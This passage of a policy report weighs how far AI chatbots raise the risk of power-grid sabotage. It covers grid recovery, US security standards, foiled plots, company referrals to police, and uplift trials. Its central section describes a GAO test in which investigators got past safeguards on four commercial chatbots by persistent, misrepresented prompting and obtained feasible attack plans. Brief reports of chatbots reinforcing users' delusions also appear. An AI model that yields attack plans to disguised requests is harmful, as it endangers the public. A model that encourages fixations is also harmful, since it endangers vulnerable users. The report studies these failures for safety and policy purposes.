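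Even when a new transformer takes two and a half years to arrive, utilities can avoid a blackout of that length by sending power around the damage, as they did after the Metcalf attack, or by installing a spare. The factory wait starts to determine the length of an outage only when the damage exceeds both the grid's spare capacity and the stock of compatible spare transformers. Longer waits therefore add little to the harm from a typical attack but a great deal to the harm from a rare one that destroys many transformers at once.

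The National Academies recommended shortening that wait with a stockpile of universal recovery transformers. These would be smaller and easier to move than normal units and would fit many sites. They would be less efficient, so utilities would use them only until the permanent replacements arrived. The Department of Homeland Security developed and tested a recovery transformer with the power industry. American utilities have also set up schemes to share spare equipment, including a common database. These measures help against storms and accidents as well as sabotage, which makes them easier to justify than defences that work only against attackers.

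After a grid collapses completely, most power plants need outside electricity to restart. Operators begin with the few plants that can start alone, use them to restart others, and build small islands of supply that they later join. They have to reconnect customers gradually, because a sudden jump in demand could shut an island down again. Braun listed spare equipment, secure communication, repair logistics and regular practice of these procedures as essential to recovery.

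American utilities practise for attacks in exercises that the standards body NERC runs every two years. After the November 2013 exercise, which simulated a severe combination of attacks, NERC concluded that the industry's mutual aid arrangements and stocks of critical spares might need strengthening. It kept the simulated outages confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how long the participants expected recovery to take.

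### The US physical security standard

In March 2014, after the Metcalf attack, FERC also ordered NERC to write a mandatory standard for the physical protection of the transmission grid. It approved the standard, CIP-014, that November. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) describes how it works. Owners of the highest-voltage substations, and of some at the next voltage level down, must identify any site whose loss could cause instability, cascading failures or an uncontrolled break-up of the grid. An independent party checks that assessment. The owners or operators must then assess the threats to each critical site and carry out a security plan, which another outside party reviews.

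By February 2018, NERC's audits had found no major failures to comply. The Congressional Research Service thought the grid was probably more secure than five years earlier, but not necessarily as secure as it needed to be given the industry's own view of the risk. The detailed audit findings are confidential, so there is no public measure of how far the standard has reduced the chance of a successful attack or the harm from one.

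The federal standard CIP-014 is designed to prevent rare, very large blackouts and does little to prevent the more common local ones. The substations that attackers damaged in Moore County and Pierce County in December 2022 belonged to local distribution systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* (2023) explains that such sites fall outside FERC's jurisdiction and that states regulate them instead. This division makes sense for preventing cascades, since neither attack affected the regional transmission system. But it also means that complying with CIP-014 would not have prevented the worst American sabotage outage of recent years.

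NERC has revised the standard several times. CIP-014-3, which FERC approved in 2022, removed an administrative requirement that companies keep their evidence of compliance on site, according to RTO Insider's *Changes to CIP-014 Receive FERC Approval* (2022). In December 2022, between the Moore County and Pierce County attacks, FERC ordered NERC to review whether the standard covered the right sites, whether the risk assessments were adequate and whether every transmission substation should have a minimum level of protection.

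NERC found that companies were carrying out the risk assessments inconsistently, and a site that an assessment misses gets no mandatory security plan. The next version, CIP-014-4, responds to that finding. The *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, records that NERC's board adopted the new version on 17 June 2026 and that NERC applied for approval on 28 July, more than three and a half years after FERC ordered the review. Approval would not extend federal protection to local substations like those in Moore County, because FERC has no authority over them.

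## Why most plots fail and which obstacles AI could lower

Two would-be burglars damaged four substations in Pierce County, yet people probably try to black out an area of the United States only a few to a few dozen times a year. Federal security rules don't cover local substations, so good security can't explain the low number. Either very few people want to do this, or something stops most of those who do before they reach a substation.

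Crenshaw and LaFree (2016) write in *Countering Terrorism* that terrorist attacks are rare and that most attempts fail or are foiled by the authorities. They mean terrorism of every kind, much of which aims to kill people, so the odds may be different for sabotage of a power grid. The foiled plots against the American grid give a better idea of where such plans fail.

### The Baltimore plot

Brandon Russell, who founded the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen, lived in Florida, and Sarah Clendaniel lived near Baltimore. According to court documents summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Woman Pleads Guilty*, they had known each other since 2018 and later became a couple. In December 2022, the month of the Moore County and Pierce County attacks, they began conspiring to destroy the Baltimore area's electricity supply.

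They planned to attack five substations on the same day, which Clendaniel said "would completely destroy this whole city". The U.S. Department of Justice put the intended loss at more than $75 million. That is about five times the repair bill at Metcalf and 25 times the damage in Pierce County, but a figure for intended loss is weak evidence of what the pair could have done.

The plot came to light because they described it to a confidential informant in January 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maryland woman sentenced to 18 years for neo-Nazi plot*. Federal agents arrested both on 3 February, about two months after the planning began. Clendaniel pleaded guilty, and in September 2024 federal judge James Bredar sentenced her to 18 years in prison and a lifetime of supervised release, with a concurrent 15 years for a firearms offence. A jury convicted Russell in early 2025. Bredar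 sentenced him to 20 years that August and called him the brains behind the operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Neo-Nazi Leader Sentenced for Planned Maryland Power Grid Attack* (2025).

Russell and Clendaniel had a strong motive and at least an outline of a plan, but they were less well placed to carry it out. Russell had tried to obtain equipment that Clendaniel lacked, and Skene (2024), in *Woman sentenced to 18 years for plotting with neo-Nazi leader*, reported that her case came to focus on past trauma, addiction and her mental state. She might well have struggled to attack five places in one day. But the plot was not harmless, since the Pierce County burglars managed to attack four substations and she could probably have attacked one.

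Other plots got no further. In 2022 three men pleaded guilty in Ohio to supporting a plan to attack substations in several parts of the country. They had discussed how months without power might start a race war. A judge later sentenced one of them to seven years and eight months and another to five years. In 2024 a federal court in North Carolina sentenced members of a neo-Nazi group, including one who received six and a half years for conspiring to destroy an energy facility. The group included former Marines but got no closer to causing a blackout than the Baltimore pair did. In November 2024 the FBI stopped an alleged plot in Nashville that involved a drone.

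All these people discussed their plans with others, which gave investigators a chance to detect the plots. Known plotters are probably more talkative than the average would-be attacker, because plots that police uncover end in detailed court filings, while people who quietly give up leave no record.

### Two theories of failure

*Understanding Why Terrorist Operations Succeed or Fail* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009), a RAND paper, argues that the outcome depends on the match between the group's capabilities and resources, the demands of the operation, and the relevance and reliability of the security measures against it. A capable group can therefore fail because it attempts something too hard, while a weak one can succeed at something easy that nobody is guarding.

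This fits the grid cases well. The Pierce County burglars had little ability, but their task required little and no effective security measure stopped them. The Baltimore pair had no more ability and attempted a much harder task, and the informant was an effective security measure. Whoever carried out the September 2026 attacks in Germany was more capable, but the grid's spare capacity kept every household supplied.

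The theory may explain failures too easily, though, because an analyst can find some mismatch to blame after any of them. To predict a result, the analyst would have to rate the attacker in advance, and the authorities usually don't know a lone attacker exists.

A chatbot can add to an attacker's abilities, but it can also lead them to attempt a harder task by making an ambitious plan look manageable. This might backfire, because someone who could have caused a local outage might instead attempt something larger and fail. In past American terrorism cases, more sophisticated plots were more likely to fail. This is only a correlation, and better tools might weaken it, but it is a reason to doubt that a more sophisticated plan is always more likely to succeed.

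Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, divided attackers' knowledge into *techne*, the abstract technical knowledge that a manual can convey, and *mētis*, the practical know-how that comes from experience. Mētis is close to what other researchers call tacit knowledge. A manual can list the steps of a task, but a novice may not recognise when a step is going wrong or know what to do if conditions differ from the description. Kenney used the distinction to challenge the belief, common at the time, that the internet let terrorists train without camps or practice.

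Kenney's argument doesn't explain small grid attacks very well. If the Pierce County men needed much tacit knowledge, it is hard to see where they got it. Kenney was writing about Islamist terrorists, who often attempted things that demand more skill. For grid attacks, tacit knowledge seems to matter most when someone wants to turn local damage into a long or widespread outage. That takes a sense of how a grid behaves under stress, which engineers develop over years of work. A lack of tacit knowledge therefore probably limits C, the harm from a successful attack, more than it limits p.

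### Motive and nerve

Lack of motive is probably the main reason N is low. The thieves and trespassers in E-ISAC's count had already found an electrical site and were willing to break the law there, but most evidently didn't want to cut off anyone's power.

AI could strengthen a motive that a person already has. Extremist encouragement to attack power grids, and instructions for doing so, circulated long before chatbots. But a chatbot, unlike a pamphlet, replies to one person for as long as that person wants to talk. Futurism and Rolling Stone have reported that ChatGPT reinforced delusional fixations that fuelled stalking, harassment and domestic violence. In one case, a man who called the chatbot his best friend killed his mother and then himself.

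These cases are weak evidence about sabotage. The users were mostly fixated on people they knew, and some were probably already ill, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. Developers also train the main chatbots to refuse to help with violence and to calm people down. A small increase in N still seems possible, and it would not take many people. If there are normally ten attempts a year, two extra attackers would raise the number by 20 percent.

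Nerve is a separate obstacle, because many people who want to do something drastic never do it. Anyone who sabotages a substation in person has to risk years in prison. Members of a group can encourage each other, as Russell seems to have done for Clendaniel, and a chatbot that agrees too readily might do the same for someone isolated. But a chatbot can't share the danger, and the person has time to reconsider on the way there, so AI advice probably lowers this obstacle only slightly. Attacking from a distance, with a drone or over a network, requires less nerve whether or not a chatbot helped with the plan.

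### Information, skill and materials

Getting information is the obstacle AI most clearly lowers, but it was already a small one. The lone attackers in Arkansas, Quebec and Utah all learned what they needed without AI.

The best argument on the other side is that a chatbot could keep some people from giving up. Finding scattered material and working out which of it is correct takes patience, and a chatbot can explain the subject at whatever level the reader needs. That could turn some vague intentions into attempts, so it would raise the number of attempts (N) more than the chance that each succeeds (p). It would help less with causing a cascading power failure, since a chatbot trained on public text is unlikely to have the necessary data on power flows.

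The internet is an imperfect precedent. In Islamist terrorism plots against the United States after September 2001, it made some things easier for plotters but was almost never necessary. In some respects it helped the police more, mainly because the plotters were incompetent. A chatbot can do much more than a web page, so its effect could be larger. But the claim that written knowledge would replace training was already common in 2010, and it was wrong or at least premature.

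AI's effect on practical skill is harder to judge. Kenney's argument concerned documents, which cannot respond to a reader's mistakes. A chatbot is closer to an instructor because it can answer follow-up questions, and many can look at a photograph of a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong. But the learner still needs time and materials to practise, and the chatbot has only the information the user notices and reports, which often leaves out the detail that matters when the user is a novice. AI probably lowers this obstacle somewhat for technical tasks in general, but the effect should be less for small acts of grid sabotage, which people have carried out without much skill.

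AI hardly affects access to materials. It can help someone find a supplier, as a search engine can, but the person still has to pay and take delivery, and the seller may keep records or become suspicious. Cost has not stopped many low-resource attackers. The pair in Baltimore lacked equipment that a chatbot could not have given them.

### Secrecy and the records that chatbots leave

A chatbot could make a plot either easier or harder to detect. An isolated person who wants advice or approval may look for it among other extremists, some of whom may be informants. If they ask a chatbot instead, the police lose a chance to hear about the plan. Russell and Clendaniel might have avoided arrest for longer if they had never confided in anyone.

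On the other hand, a conversation with a commercial chatbot leaves the company with a written record, often of the user's intentions. Cuthbertson reported one such case in The Independent. After someone damaged 17 cars in a college car park in Missouri, police spent a month gathering shoe prints, witness statements and camera footage. An alleged confession to ChatGPT then led to charges against a 19-year-old student. The record came too late to prevent that crime, but such a record could stop a repeat attacker like the man in Arkansas, who attacked the grid three times.

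A calculation with invented numbers shows how much detection matters. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if all of the following go well:

- the plan is good enough (80 percent)
- the attacker has the necessary skill (60 percent)
- the attacker gets the materials (70 percent)
- the attacker's nerve holds (60 percent)
- nobody detects the plot in time (50 percent)

Their product, p, is about 10 percent. Suppose AI raises the first figure to 95 percent and the second to 65 percent but doesn't change the figures for materials and nerve.

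| Chance of escaping detection with AI | p | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 10.4 percent | 3 percent higher |
| 50 percent | 13.0 percent | 29 percent higher |
| 60 percent | 15.6 percent | 54 percent higher |

Slightly better detection cancels nearly all of the benefit from better planning and skill (first row), while slightly worse detection almost doubles it (last row). The true figures would differ because real obstacles are not independent. For example, a skilled person probably also hides a plot better. But any estimate that covers only the quality of AI advice leaves out changes in detection, which may be just as important.

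### Company referrals to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user doesn't need to have stated a target, a method and a time.

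On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" and wrote that they were helping to disrupt violent plots (*Community safety report and new protections for teens*, title as given in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). It also announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

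The number is hard to interpret. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not report how many referrals led to arrests, which countries received them or how many conversations they came from. OpenAI also gave no count of plots against infrastructure. If no referrals concerned a power grid, the figure has little bearing on grid attacks, but even a small share would be important. One referral in fifty would be about four a quarter, or 16 a year worldwide, which is within the range of a few to a few dozen estimated for attempts in the United States.

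OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that its referrals help. One was about cyberstalking in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer. OpenAI sent information about him to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The dates imply that he was arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI made this referral before the quarter it was counting.

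Some critics think OpenAI reports too little to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that the company had banned an 18-year-old's account in June 2025 without telling the police. Canadian police allege that she killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. Futurism noted that the company's post on community safety a few days later did not mention the case. The ban did not prevent the shooting, and nobody can know whether a referral would have.

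Others object to the monitoring itself. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might report users. The digital rights group EFF argues that chat logs are as personal as email and that the police should need a warrant to get them. A warrant rule would limit what the police can demand, but it would not settle when a company should contact them unprompted.

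Mistakes are also hard to avoid because plotters are so rare. If one user in a million is planning an attack and an automated system wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand, the system will flag about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter it could catch. Human reviewers then have to clear nearly everyone flagged without dismissing the plotter. Referring users to police on weaker evidence would catch more plots, but police would also visit the homes of more people who were writing fiction or venting.

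OpenAI's published standard for notifying the police may also fit grid sabotage badly. The company prohibits the use of its tools for the "destruction of property or systems", so a user who plans such an attack risks a ban, but its promise to notify the police concerns imminent harm to other people. A long blackout can kill, as the medical examiner's homicide ruling in Moore County shows, but a reviewer might see a plan to damage equipment as a property crime. OpenAI has not published enough about its criteria to show how it would treat such a plan. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and could clarify this, although the company has not promised a breakdown of its referrals.

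### Open-weight models

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer does not see the conversation, so no company can flag it, ban the user or call the police.

This gap may not matter much for the typical plotter. Running a capable model at home takes suitable hardware and some technical confidence, and most people find it easier to use a popular app. The people in court records were often careless about secrecy. The Baltimore pair told an informant about their plan, and the student in Missouri allegedly confessed to a chatbot.

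But monitoring is most likely to catch careless people, and many of their plots would have failed anyway. Someone careful enough to think about monitoring is also more likely to succeed at the rest of a plot. The number of plots stopped by referrals will therefore overstate the harm prevented. Using a weaker model is also not much of a handicap if the user only needs an explanation of public information.

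Police can still find such a person as they did before chatbots, for instance through a worried relative or a suspicious seller. They may also find the conversations later if they seize the computer. But they lose the company's warning, and possibly the informant if the model has replaced human contacts. In the invented example, that person belongs in the last row of the table, where AI raises the chance of success by half.

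## What four chatbots produced in a US government test

In spring 2026, GAO tested whether the safeguards on commercial chatbots would stop someone from planning an attack. Its investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies that run them. All four produced plans that GAO judged feasible, and two of the plans were for attacks on the power grid.

### How GAO ran the test

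Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, asked GAO how people could misuse commercially available AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reported that the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. A covert test of private companies' products was unusual for GAO, which normally reviews how the federal government works, according to *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (FedScoop, 2026).

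After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the power grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO used usage statistics to find the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. Each chatbot went through its scenario once, so only two of the four trials involved the grid. GAO withheld the prompts and has not said which chatbot produced which plan.

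Random assignment stopped the investigators from giving each chatbot the scenario it seemed most likely to fail. But with only four chatbots, if one did worse than another, the cause could still be the chatbot, the scenario or luck. The design therefore provides no basis for ranking the models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed the comparison between them.

Safeguards triggered in all four trials, but the investigators got past them every time. Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce, though GAO noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

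The investigators had to be persistent. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said one company had discussed more than 300 of the prompts with his team. By the company's count, about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. Because these fractions are rough, a small number of replies could still have given the investigators what they wanted. If all 300 prompts fell within the 12 hours, the investigators sent one about every two and a half minutes.

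To check the plans, GAO first worked out with experts which parts it could test safely, then used research, surveillance, site visits and interviews. The experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Walsh said experts had also confirmed that the grid attack would have an impact.

*Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". GAO did not test every step, and it found mistakes. One chatbot had drawn a map with roads in the wrong places, and a site visit turned up a physical obstacle that would have hindered an attacker. Such errors are to be expected from a system that relies on descriptions of a place rather than direct observation. They don't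 make a plan useless, but an attacker who had to correct them would lose some of the time the chatbot had saved.

The experts found that the grid attack would have an "impact", but that is little help in estimating C, the harm from a successful attack. The attacks at Metcalf and on the German grid in September 2026 both had an impact, but neither caused a significant blackout. To estimate C, GAO would have needed a power-flow study of how many customers would lose electricity and for how long, and its published results don't include those figures.

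### Hours instead of weeks or months

GAO described its result more modestly than most headlines did. It wrote that the information "wasn't new", but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The first point agrees with the record of attacks from before chatbots existed.

The second half is harder to assess because nobody put together the same plans without AI, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. The time probably depends a lot on the plan. A detailed, illustrated plan for an elaborate attack might well take weeks to write without AI, but someone who wanted to damage a local substation might never write a plan, so the chatbot would save them much less time.

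Even if the estimate is right, faster planning would mainly raise N, the number of attempts, by keeping people from giving up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt an attack and another five lose interest during the research. If a chatbot keeps two of those five going, attempts rise by 20 percent, to 12. But people who would have given up over tedious reading are probably less determined than the other ten. If they succeed half as often, successful attacks rise by only 10 percent.

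Speed could also raise p, the share of attempts that succeed, by giving the police less time to discover a plot. Suppose a plot takes ten weeks, four of them for planning, and has a 50 percent chance of staying secret to the end. If the risk of discovery is the same every week, cutting the planning to half a day raises that chance to about 66 percent, which would increase p by almost a third.

The real effect is probably much smaller, because the risk of discovery varies from week to week. Police are least likely to notice a plot while the plotters are reading alone at home. The Baltimore plot came to light because the pair talked to an informant, which faster research would not have prevented. Using a commercial chatbot also creates a new risk of discovery. One of the companies locked GAO's account during the test, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings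 as guardrails fail* (2026), which drew on reporting by MS NOW.

The company locked the account only after its chatbot had provided the information, so the safeguards failed if their aim was to withhold it. But a warning sent a few hours after the plan was produced may still come days or weeks before an attack. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any one of them can fail. The test is good evidence of how the first layer performed but poor evidence about later ones, such as a referral to the police, because the investigators stopped at the plan.

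If AI made plans better, and not just faster to write, it would raise p directly. GAO did not measure whether the plans were better, because it had no plans written without AI for comparison. The gain would be small if most would-be attackers already plan well enough.

### Why four successes do not give a success rate

All four trials produced plans, but four trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Walsh said that the testing did not represent "a statistically significant sample". If the investigators' method worked only half the time, they would still get four successes in a row one time in sixteen. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for four successes in four trials runs from about 40 percent to 100 percent. For the two grid trials alone, it starts at about 16 percent.

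Those intervals also assume that the trials were independent. They probably weren't, because the same agency ran all of them and could apply what it learned in one trial to the next.

The test's main limitation is who did the testing. GAO's investigators were professionals with working hours to spend on the task, access to experts and no fear of arrest. An ordinary user might give up after the tenth refusal, or accept a wrong answer that an expert would have caught. Four hundred trials by the same team would give a precise success rate for the investigators, but not for ordinary users.

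The success rate among people who seriously want such a plan could still be fairly high. GAO described its ways around the safeguards as common, which suggests that other people could learn them, and a determined attacker can spend much longer than 12 hours. The test didn't measure this rate, so it can't rule out a high one.

Even a reliable success rate for ordinary users would measure only how often they get plans. GAO did not test any of the obstacles between having a plan and causing a blackout. It assumed an attacker would overcome all of them when it said it could have done "grave harm" if it had been malicious and carried out the plans.

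The test does show that in spring 2026 a skilled and persistent user could get a feasible plan for attacking the grid from a mainstream chatbot despite its safeguards. One success is enough to establish that refusals did not make this impossible.

### The companies' objections

In comments to GAO, all four developers conceded a good deal. Anthropic wrote that it could not verify GAO's findings but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Raw Story reported three more specific objections.

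The most important objection is that GAO had no control group to show whether someone could have found the same material with a search engine. GAO's best reply is that Hassan asked how people could misuse AI, and that testing whether safeguards hold doesn't require a control group, since a chatbot's safeguards can fail even if the material is available elsewhere. GAO had also already acknowledged that the information was not new.

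That reply works for the safeguards but not for GAO's claim about speed, which needs a baseline. GAO could have given a second team the same scenario and 12 hours with only a search engine, then asked experts to grade both sets of plans without knowing which was which. Researchers have run trials of this kind on other tasks. Without such a comparison, the GAO test is evidence about what chatbots will produce but only weak evidence about uplift.

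SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that GAO had used a paid American account. It said such accounts have a "lower risk profile" and are subject to different moderation rules. But an attacker can also buy a subscription, and the people convicted of attacks or plots against the American grid mostly lived in the United States, so a paid American account is a realistic choice for testing the threat there. The objection is stronger for other countries, since the result may not apply to a free account in Germany, for example. Paying also usually leaves a record that could help the police identify the user, but this did not stop the chatbot from answering.

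The third objection is that the companies have strengthened their safeguards since the test, which Raw Story dates to May and ABC News to April. OpenAI said the testing had used an older version of ChatGPT, and Google said it had used earlier models. This is surely true, so the result describes the products of spring 2026. But GAO released its findings on 18 November, and any audit that takes months to publish will face the same objection when models change this quickly. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so anyone who gets past the new safeguards may get a better plan.

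Repeating the test on current models, ideally with people who had no part in the first one, would settle the matter. GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked for them so they could fix the particular failures it had found, but a company can do that without fixing the general weakness. New safeguards also don't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### The response in Congress

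Hassan said on the day of the release that a terrorist could get a "concrete playbook" for a deadly attack in less than 12 hours. She also said that unless Congress acts, an attack planned and carried out with AI will eventually happen. The first statement is fair if the terrorist is as skilled and persistent as GAO's team. The second is probably true, but it would be true of almost any kind of attack that has some chance of happening each year. It does not establish whether to expect one such attack a decade or ten a year, or whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI.

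Her views matter because she is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee when the Democrats take control in January 2027. One of her first hearings will be on AI risks. GAO made no recommendations, so any official response to its findings depends largely on Congress.

Raw Story reported that Hassan wants legislation that includes a power to block the release of models without adequate safeguards, a duty on companies to report illegal activity to the police, and a process for keeping protections up to date. The first would be difficult to write because it would have to define "adequate". A determined tester got past the safeguards on all four chatbots, so none of them would have qualified in spring 2026 if the word means that nobody can get past them. If it means that most people can't, regulators would need the success rate for ordinary users, which GAO's test doesn't provide.

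A reporting duty fits the evidence better, because companies could still report warning signs that appear after a chatbot has provided a plan. It would also apply to companies that now decide for themselves when to contact the police. But a duty to report only illegal activity might miss many relevant conversations, since asking about the grid is usually legal and users may hide their purpose. A broader duty would produce many false alarms for every real plotter.

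Two narrower bills were already before the committee that Hassan will lead. LegiScan's *US HB1736* (2025) records that the first had passed the House and reached the Senate on 20 November 2025. The second is a Senate version introduced on 11 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *US SB4762* (2026). Both would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorist use of generative AI every year. Neither had left the committee by September, and both will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in early January.

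Yearly assessments could provide some of the missing data, but perhaps not on low-resource attackers. In his office's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026), Rick Scott, the Florida Republican sponsoring the Senate bill, described it as covering designated terrorist organisations. The burglars in Pierce County belonged to no such organisation, and an assessment limited to designated groups would leave out most of the people who have blacked out parts of the American grid. The bill would at least make the assessments public.

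A second request to GAO comes closer to the question of added risk. In March, Pfluger (2026), a Texas Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on counterterrorism and intelligence, asked GAO what is known about how extremists' use of AI has changed their ability to act. He also asked how extremists' use of AI has changed the work of the police and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies work with technology companies to detect it. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026) lists propaganda and faster radicalisation among his concerns. Both would raise N by giving more people a motive, an effect that no test of attack plans can measure. To answer him, GAO would have to study what extremists have done with AI, because a second covert test would not be enough.

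## What controlled trials say about AI help for novices

GAO's test had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much a chatbot improves on a search engine. Other researchers have measured that difference by giving novices the same task with and without AI. They studied biology, hacking and weapons of mass destruction, not sabotage, so their results apply to the grid only indirectly, but those results are the best evidence on whether beginners can put a chatbot's advice into practice.

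### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether chatbots help beginners build bicycle wheels. They recruit 200 people who have never built one and randomly assign 100 to each of two groups. Everyone gets the same parts and tools, and has four hours to build a wheel. One group can use the ordinary internet, and the other can also use a chatbot. An examiner who doesn't know who built which wheel checks whether each one spins straight.

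Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything except access to the chatbot. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might all choose the chatbot, and any better results due to their motivation would look like uplift from the chatbot.

Say that 20 wheels pass in the internet group and 30 in the chatbot group. Researchers could report the uplift in any of these ways:

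| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 30% − 20% | 10 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 30% ÷ 20% | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | 1.7 |

All three describe the same wheels, but the odds ratio makes the chatbot look the most useful. The gap between the two ratios grows as success becomes more common.

Luck could also explain some of the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.92 to 2.46. It includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result is not statistically significant. But it also includes a doubling of the success rate, so the trial has not shown that the chatbot is useless. With four times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to 1.17 to 1.92, which excludes 1.

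### Written tasks and plans

In the best-known early trial, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model (recounted in Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). RAND reported in 2024 that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. The models dated from summer 2023, so the trial is now mostly of historical interest.

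Novices with newer models have done much better on tasks that require no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets that experts had also taken.

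Zhang and colleagues say AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. The trial was also only partly randomised, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, but the effect is large enough that neither point removes it.

It is less clear how much the novices themselves could do. The models often scored higher alone than the people using them, and many of the answers seem to have contained model-written text. The result may therefore partly measure how well people can pass on an AI's answer, which is enough for a written question but not for a physical task.

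AI gave no clear benefit on one virology task. The internet group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53 percent, a difference too small to show which group did better. Unlike in the other tasks, everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the AI group's advantage in finding information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants, which makes the comparison less reliable. If their explanation is right, AI should add little to attacks for which the information is already easy to find, as it was for the people who sabotaged power grids before chatbots existed.

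The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

### A stricter test of attack plans

Trials like these are hard to compare because each team defines a novice, a realistic attack and a worrying result differently. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, proposed a framework for defining all three before the trial starts. They used it to test an unreleased AI model on plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

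Their framework requires participants who resemble plausible attackers. For most of these weapons, that meant people who had passed at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The researchers excluded people with no training because they probably couldn't act on the advice, and experts because they could already do much of the work without AI. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants. Each received a profile of an imaginary attacker with a life history, a motive and a limited budget.

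The participants formed three groups. One planned with only public tools such as a search engine, one planned with AI from the start, and one planned without AI on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. This let the researchers measure separately how much AI helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

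The framework counts uplift as material only if AI improves at least one measure of plan quality by a tenth of its scale or more and the improvement is statistically significant. Both conditions must hold for writing a plan and for revising one. This protects against false alarms, but the framework would not count the uplift from a model that greatly helped people write a plan but didn't help them revise one.

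Only radiological plans crossed the threshold, but in every field the experts judged that some AI-assisted plans reflected expert-level instruction, from 19 percent in biology to 69 percent in chemistry. Expert-sounding advice is therefore poor evidence of uplift, which is a reason for caution about the plans GAO obtained. Amazon retrained the model and changed its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

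Requiring realistic participants is sensible, but the same entry requirements would be wrong for a trial about sabotage, because the Pierce County burglars didn't need a university course in electrical engineering. A one-page profile also can't give a volunteer an attacker's determination or fear of arrest, and the volunteers had only hours to write a plan, while a real attacker could take months.

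No one carried out any of the plans, so the experts estimated whether they would work. Gupta and colleagues compared those estimates with how often past plots had led to an attack. A similar test for the grid would need a good estimate of p, the share of attempts that succeed, which the public record doesn't provide.

### Practical work in a laboratory

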